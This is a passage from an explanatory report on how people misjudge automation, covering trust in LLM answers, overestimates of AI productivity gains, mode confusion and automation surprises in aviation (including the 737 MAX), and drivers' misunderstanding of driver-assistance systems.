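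The second group of participants also answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers controlled whether Theta was right. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, ranging only from 74% to 77% depending on which video they had seen, if any. So the videos changed people's beliefs but didn't measurably change how much they relied on Theta overall.

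The machine video did change how people responded when Theta contradicted itself, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the area has banned diving. People who had watched the video accepted 57% of these answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They may have read more critically, but the study covered only a short session of trivia questions and can't show how long the effect lasts.

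### Judging an answer by how it reads

When people can't check whether an answer is right, they have to judge it by other cues, such as whether it contradicts itself. Participants in the Theta experiment agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference, though participants agreed with its wrong answers slightly more often (80%) than its right ones (71%).

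It's reasonable to distrust an answer that contradicts itself, but an LLM can easily write a wrong answer that is clear, detailed and consistent. All of Theta's answers were about 100 words long and in a similar style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. It does show that an answer's consistency can change what people do, even when they don't know whether the answer is true.

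The evidence on confident tone is less direct. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which people relied less on AI when it conveyed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging an LLM's answers when its wording matched its internal confidence. Both results suggest that people treat wording as a clue to how reliable an answer is. If so, an LLM that sounds equally sure of everything will leave people too confident in its weakest answers. Neither result shows how much tone contributes to people's overall confidence in LLMs.

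### When experience doesn't correct the belief

People can keep false beliefs about an AI even as they use it more. Players in the object-labelling games did gradually learn where the AI went wrong, because each round showed them whether they had won or lost money, but ordinary use often gives no such feedback. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its user notices only half of the errors. As far as the user can tell, the chatbot is 90% accurate, and more use won't change that unless they get better at spotting errors.

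Even a simple question like whether AI saves time is hard to answer from experience. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 participants in total, using 24 tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you note. People working alone could finish each task in under five minutes. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did the tasks.

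People expected the chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, it slowed people down by about 10 seconds. They estimated well how long a task would take them alone (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual), but they expected it to take 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86.

This belief seems specific to AI. People expected help from another, highly intelligent participant to save them only about 11 seconds.

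The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is well out of date, but a better model wouldn't have helped much with the main delay. People spent 49 of the 86 seconds writing the prompt, even though 41% of prompts were copied from the instructions. The finding may not apply to longer tasks, where AI could save more time.

Yu and colleagues also found that people who could choose used the chatbot on 47% of tasks, although a separate group had predicted only 33%. In the last study, some people first had to do two tasks with AI, while others did two tasks alone. When both groups could choose on two more easy tasks, those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Using AI also made people less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was. The researchers measured the effect only minutes later, and they note that people may just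 have stuck with what they had been doing.

Mistakes like these do little harm, but experts can make them on larger tasks too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI.

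Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The participants' predictions correlated fairly well with how long each task took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59), but they misjudged the effect of AI. This may be because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

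The developers' belief that AI made them faster probably affected what they did. They could choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, but they used it on about 84% of those tasks in the analysed screen recordings. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism about AI as one of five likely reasons for the slowdown, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the AI's low reliability, but caution that their evidence on causes is only suggestive. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might be a good reason to use it even if it is slower, but doesn't explain why they thought it was faster.

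The slowdown is probably out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. From the remaining data, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those that developers expected AI to help most.

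Developers' estimates of how much AI helps them have risen as well. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much it increased the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the increase.

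AI tools have kept improving. In METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Developers who say that AI speeds them up may well be right by now. But the pilot compared two AI models and had no group working without AI, so we can't judge from it whether a threefold speed-up is realistic.

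## What did aviation learn from automation surprises?

Unlike most users of AI, airline pilots train and pass tests on their automation, which follows fixed rules, and they use it nearly every working day. Yet it still regularly does things that experienced pilots don't expect. Aviation researchers have studied these automation surprises since the 1980s, and their work shows which wrong beliefs can persist despite training and experience.

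### Modes

Much of this research concerns the flight management system, the computers and controls that can fly an airliner along a planned route. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes how it works on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type in a whole route, including altitudes and speeds, and the system will follow it without further instructions. When plans change quickly, they can instead dial a single target, such as a new altitude, into a panel and press a button to send the aircraft there.

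A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it aims for. In one mode the aircraft climbs at a fixed rate, and in another it climbs at whatever rate keeps its airspeed constant. Pilots have at least five ways to change altitude. Short labels on their displays show which modes are active, but the targets may be on a different display.

Modes also change without a command from the pilot. When an aircraft reaches its target altitude, it switches from climbing to level flight. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the system may change mode to keep the airspeed safe. A pilot who misses such a change may develop mode confusion, the mistaken belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. This is dangerous because the same action can have different effects in different modes.

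### A missed altitude, step by step

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.

| What the captain did | What the autopilot did | What the display showed |
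|---|---|---|
| Set 5,000 feet as the target and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Armed "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft level off at the target | "ALT" in the window for armed modes |
| Passing 4,000 feet, switched to climbing at a constant airspeed | Changed the climb mode and left capture armed | "ALT" still in the window |
| Nothing for three seconds | Entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture | "ALT CAP" in the window for the climb mode; the window for armed modes went blank |
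| A tenth of a second later, turned a wheel to climb at about 4,000 feet per minute | Returned to climbing at a fixed rate, with nothing to stop it at 5,000 feet | The window for armed modes stayed blank |

The captain evidently expected the wheel to change only the aircraft's climb rate. That would have been correct moments earlier, but once the autopilot had begun to level off, choosing a new climb rate also cancelled the level-off. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet and the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He took over and levelled off at about 5,500 feet, which in a real flight could have been another aircraft's airspace.

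His explanation was also wrong. Altitude capture did arm, and he cancelled its effect himself when he turned the wheel. If he had left the simulator believing that capture sometimes fails to arm, he might have checked more carefully at the start of each climb that it was armed, which would not have prevented this mistake. A pilot learns from a surprise that something in their mental model is wrong, but they still have to work out what.

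Inattention may explain why the pilot didn't catch the mistake afterwards, but not why he turned the wheel, since nobody can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second. At 4,000 feet per minute, he had roughly 15 seconds to notice the blank window in front of him and understand what it meant before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

A similar mode change contributed to a fatal Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods explain that the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Doing so at that point put the aircraft into "open descent" mode, in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew discovered this only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

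Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot didn't expect the mode to change, and so may not have been watching the display that would have shown the change. If so, his wrong belief led to his inattention. Pilots can't watch every display all the time, so they use their mental model of the automation to decide which one to look at and when.

### How often pilots are surprised

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they still didn't understand.

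Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and report broadly similar answers. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so, so the survey is more useful for its descriptions of what went wrong than for estimating how common surprises were.

Many automation surprises concerned descents. In 38 reports, pilots said they didn't understand how the system planned or flew a descent, and in some cases the aircraft failed to start down at the planned point. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet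 per minute to get back to the planned path.

Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, and 54 more described the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and the correct format for some entries depended on the version. Like the players whose AI acquired new errors after an update, these pilots applied knowledge that was correct for one version to another.

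More recently, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots in *Automation surprise* and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year, or roughly one per hundred flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

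Most surprises are harmless because aviation has many ways to catch a mistake. The pilot can take over, another pilot is watching, and air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. The rates are only partly reassuring, because rare combinations of circumstances will eventually occur when many thousands of pilots are flying.

### What pilots don't know about their automation

Surveys can count only the surprises pilots have already had. To find gaps in pilots' knowledge that had not yet caused trouble, Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 with passengers and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers gave the pilots ordinary tasks, introduced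 a few unusual events, and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight.

Routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, each caused difficulty for fewer than six of the 20. Unusual situations were much harder.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the automatic throttle drives the engines towards takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the throttles back before then must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

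The pilots also had trouble with the automatic approach mode, which guides the aircraft down towards the runway. A pilot may have to leave this mode quickly if air traffic control orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, so in an emergency they might have tried the wrong one first.

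In a third test, the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, and the display indicated this by removing some symbols. As with the missed altitude at 5,000 feet, pilots had to notice that something had disappeared. Some took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. About half of the pilots also didn't know what the failure would do to the aircraft.

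Some pilots had the right knowledge but failed to use it. After the flight, three could describe how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff, but they had not applied this knowledge when asked about abandoning a takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge". These pilots would have passed a written test, so it would not have revealed the problem.

Others were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can go a long time without discovering these gaps because they can keep using a few modes they understand well, and the situations that would expose the gaps are rare. Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate the mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three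 of the other tasks.

The experiment was small and used volunteers from one airline. It also measured some dangerous errors by asking pilots what they would do, so it can't show how many would have made the same mistake with the throttles moving under their hands. Two of the pilots who gave incomplete answers said they would have held the throttles back, but a pilot who doesn't know that the throttles will advance has little reason to hold them.

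Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested pilots' knowledge on a larger scale. They gave 202 airline pilots questionnaires, each describing three of five situations in which automation behaved unexpectedly, and asked what could have caused the behaviour. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. The researchers accepted an explanation if it gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not explain how that cause produced the behaviour.

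| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing when the pilot set a lower altitude just as it was beginning to level off | 49% |
| Ignored a command to turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| Failed to join the new approach after a change of runway | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes on a programmed descent | 21% |

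The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures are numbers of pilots.

Pilots did best when they could reason from their own experience of flying. A person who approaches the radio beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it, as the autopilot does. The next two situations depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flight, such as a minimum height before the autopilot will turn. The last two depend on calculations and stored data that pilots can't easily see. Pilots seem to understand automation best where it has the same difficulties as a human pilot, much as people judge an LLM by what a person could do.

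How well pilots explained these events did not vary measurably with rank, total flying hours or time in automated aircraft, even though the captains averaged about 10,900 hours and the first officers about 2,400. However, de Boer and Hurts found that less experienced pilots had more surprises. Experienced pilots may learn to avoid situations they don't understand, which would reduce surprises without improving their explanations.

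The questionnaire has an advantage over accident reports as evidence of what pilots believe. The pilots answered it in a discussion session, not while flying, so workload and divided attention can't explain their wrong answers. But some of the situations may not have applied to the aircraft they flew, and a pilot who can't explain the automation's behaviour may still know how to deal with it.

### Complacency or confusion?

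Researchers disagree about why automation surprises happen, and the disagreement affects what to do about them. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two explanations.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that people who use reliable automation for a long time come to trust it too much and pay less attention to it. This habit grows stronger as long as nothing goes wrong, and they then miss the signs of a failure when one finally happens. On this account, pilots need help to stay vigilant.

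Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field proposed the second account of automation surprises in 2016. They described pilots as constantly trying to make sense of what the aircraft is doing. A pilot fits new information into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then has to find a new explanation. De Boer and Dekker trace the mismatch to gaps in pilots' knowledge and weak feedback from the automation. If this account is right, pilots need better displays, simpler designs and practice with confusing situations.

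An overtrusting pilot is wrong about how often the system fails, while a confused pilot is wrong about what it does when it is working normally. Telling pilots to be more suspicious might help the overtrusting pilot, but it would help the confused pilot less, because that pilot wouldn't know what to look for.

De Boer and Dekker used the survey of 200 Dutch pilots to test the two accounts against each other in three ways.

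De Boer and Dekker first asked pilots whether their latest automation surprise had reduced their trust in the automation. They reasoned that if overtrust were the cause, even one surprise could reduce trust considerably. Of 180 pilots, 59% reported no change, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. De Boer and Dekker treat this as evidence against complacency as the explanation. But a pilot whose trust is unchanged after a surprise could also be complacent.

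They then asked who had noticed the surprise. If pilots had stopped paying attention, we would expect that an alarm or a colleague often had to alert them. But 89% said they had noticed it themselves. This is weak evidence too, because pilots can report only the surprises they remember, and they may prefer to remember having caught the problem. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge this possibility but consider it slightly far-fetched.

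Finally, they asked what had caused the surprise, and allowed more than one answer. The most common answer by far was a system malfunction, which pilots gave for 63% of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker argue that aviation systems rarely malfunction, so most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working correctly. They therefore count this answer as support for the explanation based on gaps in knowledge. They may be right, since the captain in the simulator also blamed the equipment for something he had done himself. But the pilots didn't say they had misunderstood the system, and the survey had no independent record of what happened.

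Without this reinterpretation, the third test favours neither account. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots blamed a lack of knowledge in 19% of cases and too much trust in 12%, but these percentages may have different bases. The 12% is a share of the 315 reasons that pilots gave. As a share of the 180 surprises, the base De Boer and Dekker use for malfunctions, it is 21%. If the 19% is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

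The survey therefore does little to settle the dispute. The simulator experiment and the written explanations are better evidence that pilots have important gaps in their knowledge, because researchers could compare the pilots' answers with what the automation does, but they don't show what share of surprises these gaps cause. Fatigue may also contribute, since de Boer and Hurts found more surprises among pilots whose duty periods exceeded eight hours.

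### Finding mode confusion before it happens

Designers can look for some automation surprises before pilots encounter them. They describe both the machine and the pilot's mental model of it as state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A computer then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and checks for a state where they do not match.

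Rushby applied this to the missed altitude. He described the autopilot using only two facts: which of four climb or level-flight modes it is in, and whether altitude capture is armed. The aircraft will level off at its target altitude if capture is armed or if the autopilot has already entered the levelling-off mode.

In the pilot's simpler mental model, pressing the capture button tells the aircraft to level off at the target, and that instruction stands until the aircraft gets there or the pilot presses the button again. This model leaves out the levelling-off mode. A good mental model leaves out details the pilot doesn't need, so the omission is a problem only if it could lead the pilot to expect the wrong thing.

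| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fixed climb rate | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Fixed climb rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near its target | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot chooses a new climb rate | Fixed climb rate | No | **No** | **Yes** |

After the third event, the pilot doesn't know that capture is no longer armed, but this is harmless because the aircraft will still level off. After the fourth event, not knowing this leads the pilot to expect the wrong behavior from the aircraft. A program called Murφ found this sequence in about a quarter of a second on a 1990s computer.

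The example is small enough to check by hand. There are four modes, capture is either armed or not, and the pilot either expects the aircraft to level off or doesn't, so there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Checking programs become useful when a system has too many states for a person to check. Rushby notes that engineers routinely used such programs on designs with tens of millions of states.

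Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the fault by hand, and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its target altitude. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new disagreement between the two models: a pilot who told the aircraft to stop climbing partway up would now cancel the capture without expecting to. Rushby corrected that, and Murφ found another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling-off, intending to cancel, the aircraft would level off anyway. The two models agreed in every state only after a further change.

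The method can also test a display. Rushby added a pilot who sometimes forgets whether capture is armed, and a light that shows whether it is. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the repaired design produced no surprises. Some displays don't give the pilot enough information to avoid surprises. Rushby cites work by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann on an autopilot then in service whose pilots could not always predict the effect of their own actions.

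The result depends on pilots looking at the light every time, but the captain in the simulator had a tenth of a second to do so. Rushby acknowledges that the method covers only a small part of human thinking and ignores the limits of attention. The method also needs a plausible mental model to start from, which designers might take from training manuals or interviews with pilots. If Murφ finds no disagreement, the design is consistent with that mental model, but real pilots may have a different one.

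Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied the idea outside aviation in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examining a specification for a system with a driver. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for communicating the system's state clearly to the driver. Another 23 violations arose from ambiguities in the specification that would have let two manufacturers follow it and still build systems that behaved differently.

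This approach suits automation with a fixed set of modes and known rules for switching between them. A chatbot has no comparable list of states that determine whether it will answer correctly, so nobody can check every way its behaviour might differ from what a user expects. Designers can still check the parts of an AI product that follow fixed rules, such as when an agent must ask permission before acting.

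### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the cases above, pilots could in principle have learned how the automation worked. But Boeing left an important function of the 737 MAX out of the information it gave pilots.

The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. If the pilots raised the nose again with the electric trim switches, MCAS could push it back down five seconds later.

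This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report a year later. It listed the lack of guidance about MCAS in pilots' manuals and training as a contributing factor, because this made it harder for crews to respond correctly. It also found that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions, although they followed industry guidelines.

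Boeing had reasoned that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS to deal with its failure. To them, it would look like the aircraft moving its own trim when it shouldn't, and they already had a procedure for that, which included switching off the electric trim. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the nose go down, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several alerts, including a shaking control column that warned of a stall. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of them.

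The pilots had an incomplete understanding of the aircraft, and Boeing wrongly assumed they would respond correctly to any unwanted trim movement. That assumption made the gap in their knowledge seem acceptable, because pilots who responded correctly would hardly need to know the cause.

Missing information alone was not enough to cause a crash. The Indonesian investigators found that the same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew didn't know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, who could help without flying the aircraft.

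After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and US regulators reminded airlines of the procedure for unwanted trim movement, and Boeing told them about MCAS, but this did not prevent a second crash. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the crew switched off the electric trim, but when they tried to adjust the trim by hand, the first officer said it wasn't working. The automatic trim later moved the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

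## What happens when drivers overestimate driver assistance?

Unlike an airline pilot, a driver needs no special training to use automation. A driver can buy a car that steers and brakes by itself and use both functions on the way home. The driver's knowledge of the system may come from a salesperson, a manual or an online video.

### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Driver assistance usually combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A car that does both at once is at Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The driver must still watch the road constantly and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation, even without a warning.

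Systems with similar names can differ a lot. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) counted 39 car models with lane centring and another 147 with "lane keeping". Lane keeping only corrects the steering when the car is about to leave its lane, and often can't handle curves.

Watching a system work can also give drivers the wrong idea of its limits. Russell and colleagues describe a 2012 simulator experiment by Itoh, in which some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a stopped vehicle, which it couldn't do. Itoh suggested that they expected this because they had repeatedly seen the system slow down behind vehicles that were coming to a stop. It was a natural guess, since a human driver who can brake for a stopping vehicle can also brake for a stopped one.

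Many owners have gaps like this. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) cites one survey in which only 42% of owners of adaptive cruise control knew all three of the limits it asked about. In another, 47% of owners had misconceptions, such as that the system would have no trouble with a stationary vehicle. The paper's own survey of 287 users in China covered more advanced systems, such as those that change lanes automatically. Only 27 participants (9%) had a relatively strong understanding of even the two basic functions, although participants rated their familiarity with driver assistance at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

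### Crashing with eyes on the road

Drivers who poorly understand driver assistance might still be safe if they watch the road and brake when they see a hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that they don't always do this. The researchers, who worked at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

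Reminders to supervise the automation kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object they hit.

Getting these drivers to look at the road didn't prevent their crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. After half an hour in which the car had handled everything, they apparently expected it to handle this too, and they found out too late that it wouldn't.

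The instructions may have become inert knowledge, which people have but fail to use when they need it, as happened with some pilots and their automatic throttle. A driver can know that the system has limits and still not recognise that it can't handle the object ahead.

Other explanations are possible. People's minds wander during long, dull tasks, so a driver can look straight at something without thinking about it. The 28% also combines the car and the bag, and some drivers may have thought that hitting a bag was harmless. But when a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, several drivers were looking at the road and didn't brake. They later said they had wanted to "see what the car would do," which fits the first explanation well.

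### Changing what drivers expect

To measure the effect of expectations alone, researchers have to change what drivers expect without changing the car. Russell and colleagues did this at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

The study used an Infiniti Q50 with steering modified to work either well or badly. At its best, the steering kept the car centred and handled most curves. At its worst, it let the car drift from side to side in its lane and couldn't get round curves without help. The 96 participants were told either that they would "likely need to intervene" or that they might need to "in rare circumstances". This description matched the car for half of them and was wrong for the other half.

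Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads, then made 12 runs on a closed test track, where the researchers had them text or watch videos on some runs. On the seventh run, each participant faced one of two unexpected events without warning. For half of them, a safety driver in the back seat used hidden controls to steer the car out of its lane. For the other half, the vehicle directly ahead swerved away to reveal a slower one.

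On public roads, drivers who expected good steering had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample, whether or not the steering was good. This estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.0 (no effect) to 9.3. The two groups were almost equally likely to keep their hands on the wheel for a whole sample (63 of 144 samples with high expectations and 66 of 144 with low). If the description made a difference, it mostly affected how long drivers let go rather than whether they did.

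On the test track, drivers with high expectations looked away from the road about one second more in every 15 when the steering was good, but the description had no clear effect when the steering was poor. Drivers can feel a car drifting in its lane, so the poor steering may have corrected the impression the description gave them, while the good steering confirmed it. If so, overestimation is likely to last longest in cars that rarely make mistakes.

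The descriptions had no significant effect on how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the descriptions differed only in what they said about steering, while half of the participants faced a slow vehicle ahead, which the cruise control was meant to handle. The cruise control could also slow the car enough, so drivers who waited came to no harm. Waiting would have been much more dangerous on the Volvo researchers' track.

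After the surprise, the odds that drivers kept their hands off the wheel fell by about half, and drivers spent less time looking away from the road, especially during videos. This happened even though the researchers had told drivers there would be no more planned surprises. Every participant had a surprise, so there was no comparison group, but drivers usually become less attentive as they get used to automation.

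Drivers changed their behaviour after the surprise, but their ratings of how much they trusted the steering did not fall significantly. Those ratings rose over the study as a whole.

### Knowing specific limits

A description of a system may help drivers more if it specifies which situations to watch for. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020), a simulator study with 78 drivers, compared people with strong and weak mental models of adaptive cruise control. Everyone learned how to turn the system on and adjust it, but only the strong group received detailed information about its limits. The strong group then scored 93% on a test of their understanding, and the weak group scored 66%.

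In three of the situations, the cruise control didn't respond to the obstacle ahead, which was a work zone, a slow motorcycle or a vehicle to one side of the lane. The strong group was more likely to switch the system off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two obstacles. In all three situations, drivers in the weak group who switched it off took longer to do so and got much closer to the obstacle. Collisions were rare but more common in the weak group.

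Some of this difference may come from experience rather than information. The researchers assigned people to the two groups by their answers to a screening questionnaire, not at random, and the questionnaire asked about their experience with adaptive cruise control. Separating the two effects would require a randomised comparison.

The strong group was also more likely to switch the system off when it was already slowing properly for a slow vehicle. This is a sensible precaution if taking over is easy, but it shows that drivers who know a system's limits may also intervene when they don't need to.

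Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, also found that users' mental models affected how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of trust.

### Descriptions, practice and failures

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested what happens when the first description of a system leaves out its limits. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes this experiment and a later one on real roads.

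In the first experiment, 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks, using identical adaptive cruise control. Before they started, 17 read an accurate description of the system, 17 read one that left out its problems, and 17 read one that warned of extra problems that never occurred.

Participants also worked on a visual side task while they drove. A driver who expects trouble should do less of the task and watch the road more. Drivers given the accurate description did this when they came to situations the cruise control might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description started doing it only after they had experienced the problem once, which could be too late in a real car.

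Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read the accurate description, although they saw the same failures as everyone else. It fell steadily among those who had read the idealised one, which left out the system's limits. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred trusted the system less at first, but their trust then grew too. A carmaker that wants customers to trust its system therefore has a commercial reason to tell them about its limits.

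But drivers gradually forgot about problems they didn't encounter. Those given the exaggerated warnings were already less watchful by the second drive. Forgetting a false warning does no harm, but drivers forgot true ones too. In the experiment on real roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual, drove the same route ten times over two months, and tended to forget the limits they never ran into. Drivers are most likely to forget rare problems, which they also have the least practice in handling. The thesis recommends reminding drivers about these problems periodically, for example on a display in the car.

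Drivers do learn from ordinary use. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (2022) followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, their understanding improved on average, mostly because they learned more about the system's limits. By the end, their knowledge and driving both fell between those of the weak and strong groups in the earlier simulator study.

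Drivers who began with a good understanding of the system improved, but those who began with a poor one did not, and some got worse. A few of the drivers who began with a poor understanding were also highly confident that they understood the system. They are unlikely to look up what they don't know, and six months without an accident may have convinced them that they were right.

Drivers might learn faster by practising in situations that the system can't handle. AAA's *When it Comes to Driving Assistance Technology, Familiarity Breeds Understanding* (2023) mentions past research suggesting that this exposure helps, and announces a study of how the number and type of these situations affect drivers' understanding.

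A car could also tell drivers about a limit just before they reach it. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested an interface that used sounds, steering-wheel feedback and a visual indicator to show when automation was near its limits. The 40 participants drove a simulator in several sessions over three weeks, some with this interface and others with a basic display. The interface improved drivers' knowledge of the automation but didn't necessarily make them drive better when the automation stopped working.

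| How drivers learned | What they gained | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate description before driving | They could watch for a problem before meeting it for the first time | They forgot limits they didn't encounter, and some crashed despite instructions |
| Ordinary practice | Better average knowledge of limits after six months | Drivers who began with a poor understanding didn't improve |
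| Experiencing a failure | More attention to the road afterwards | The first failure could be a crash |

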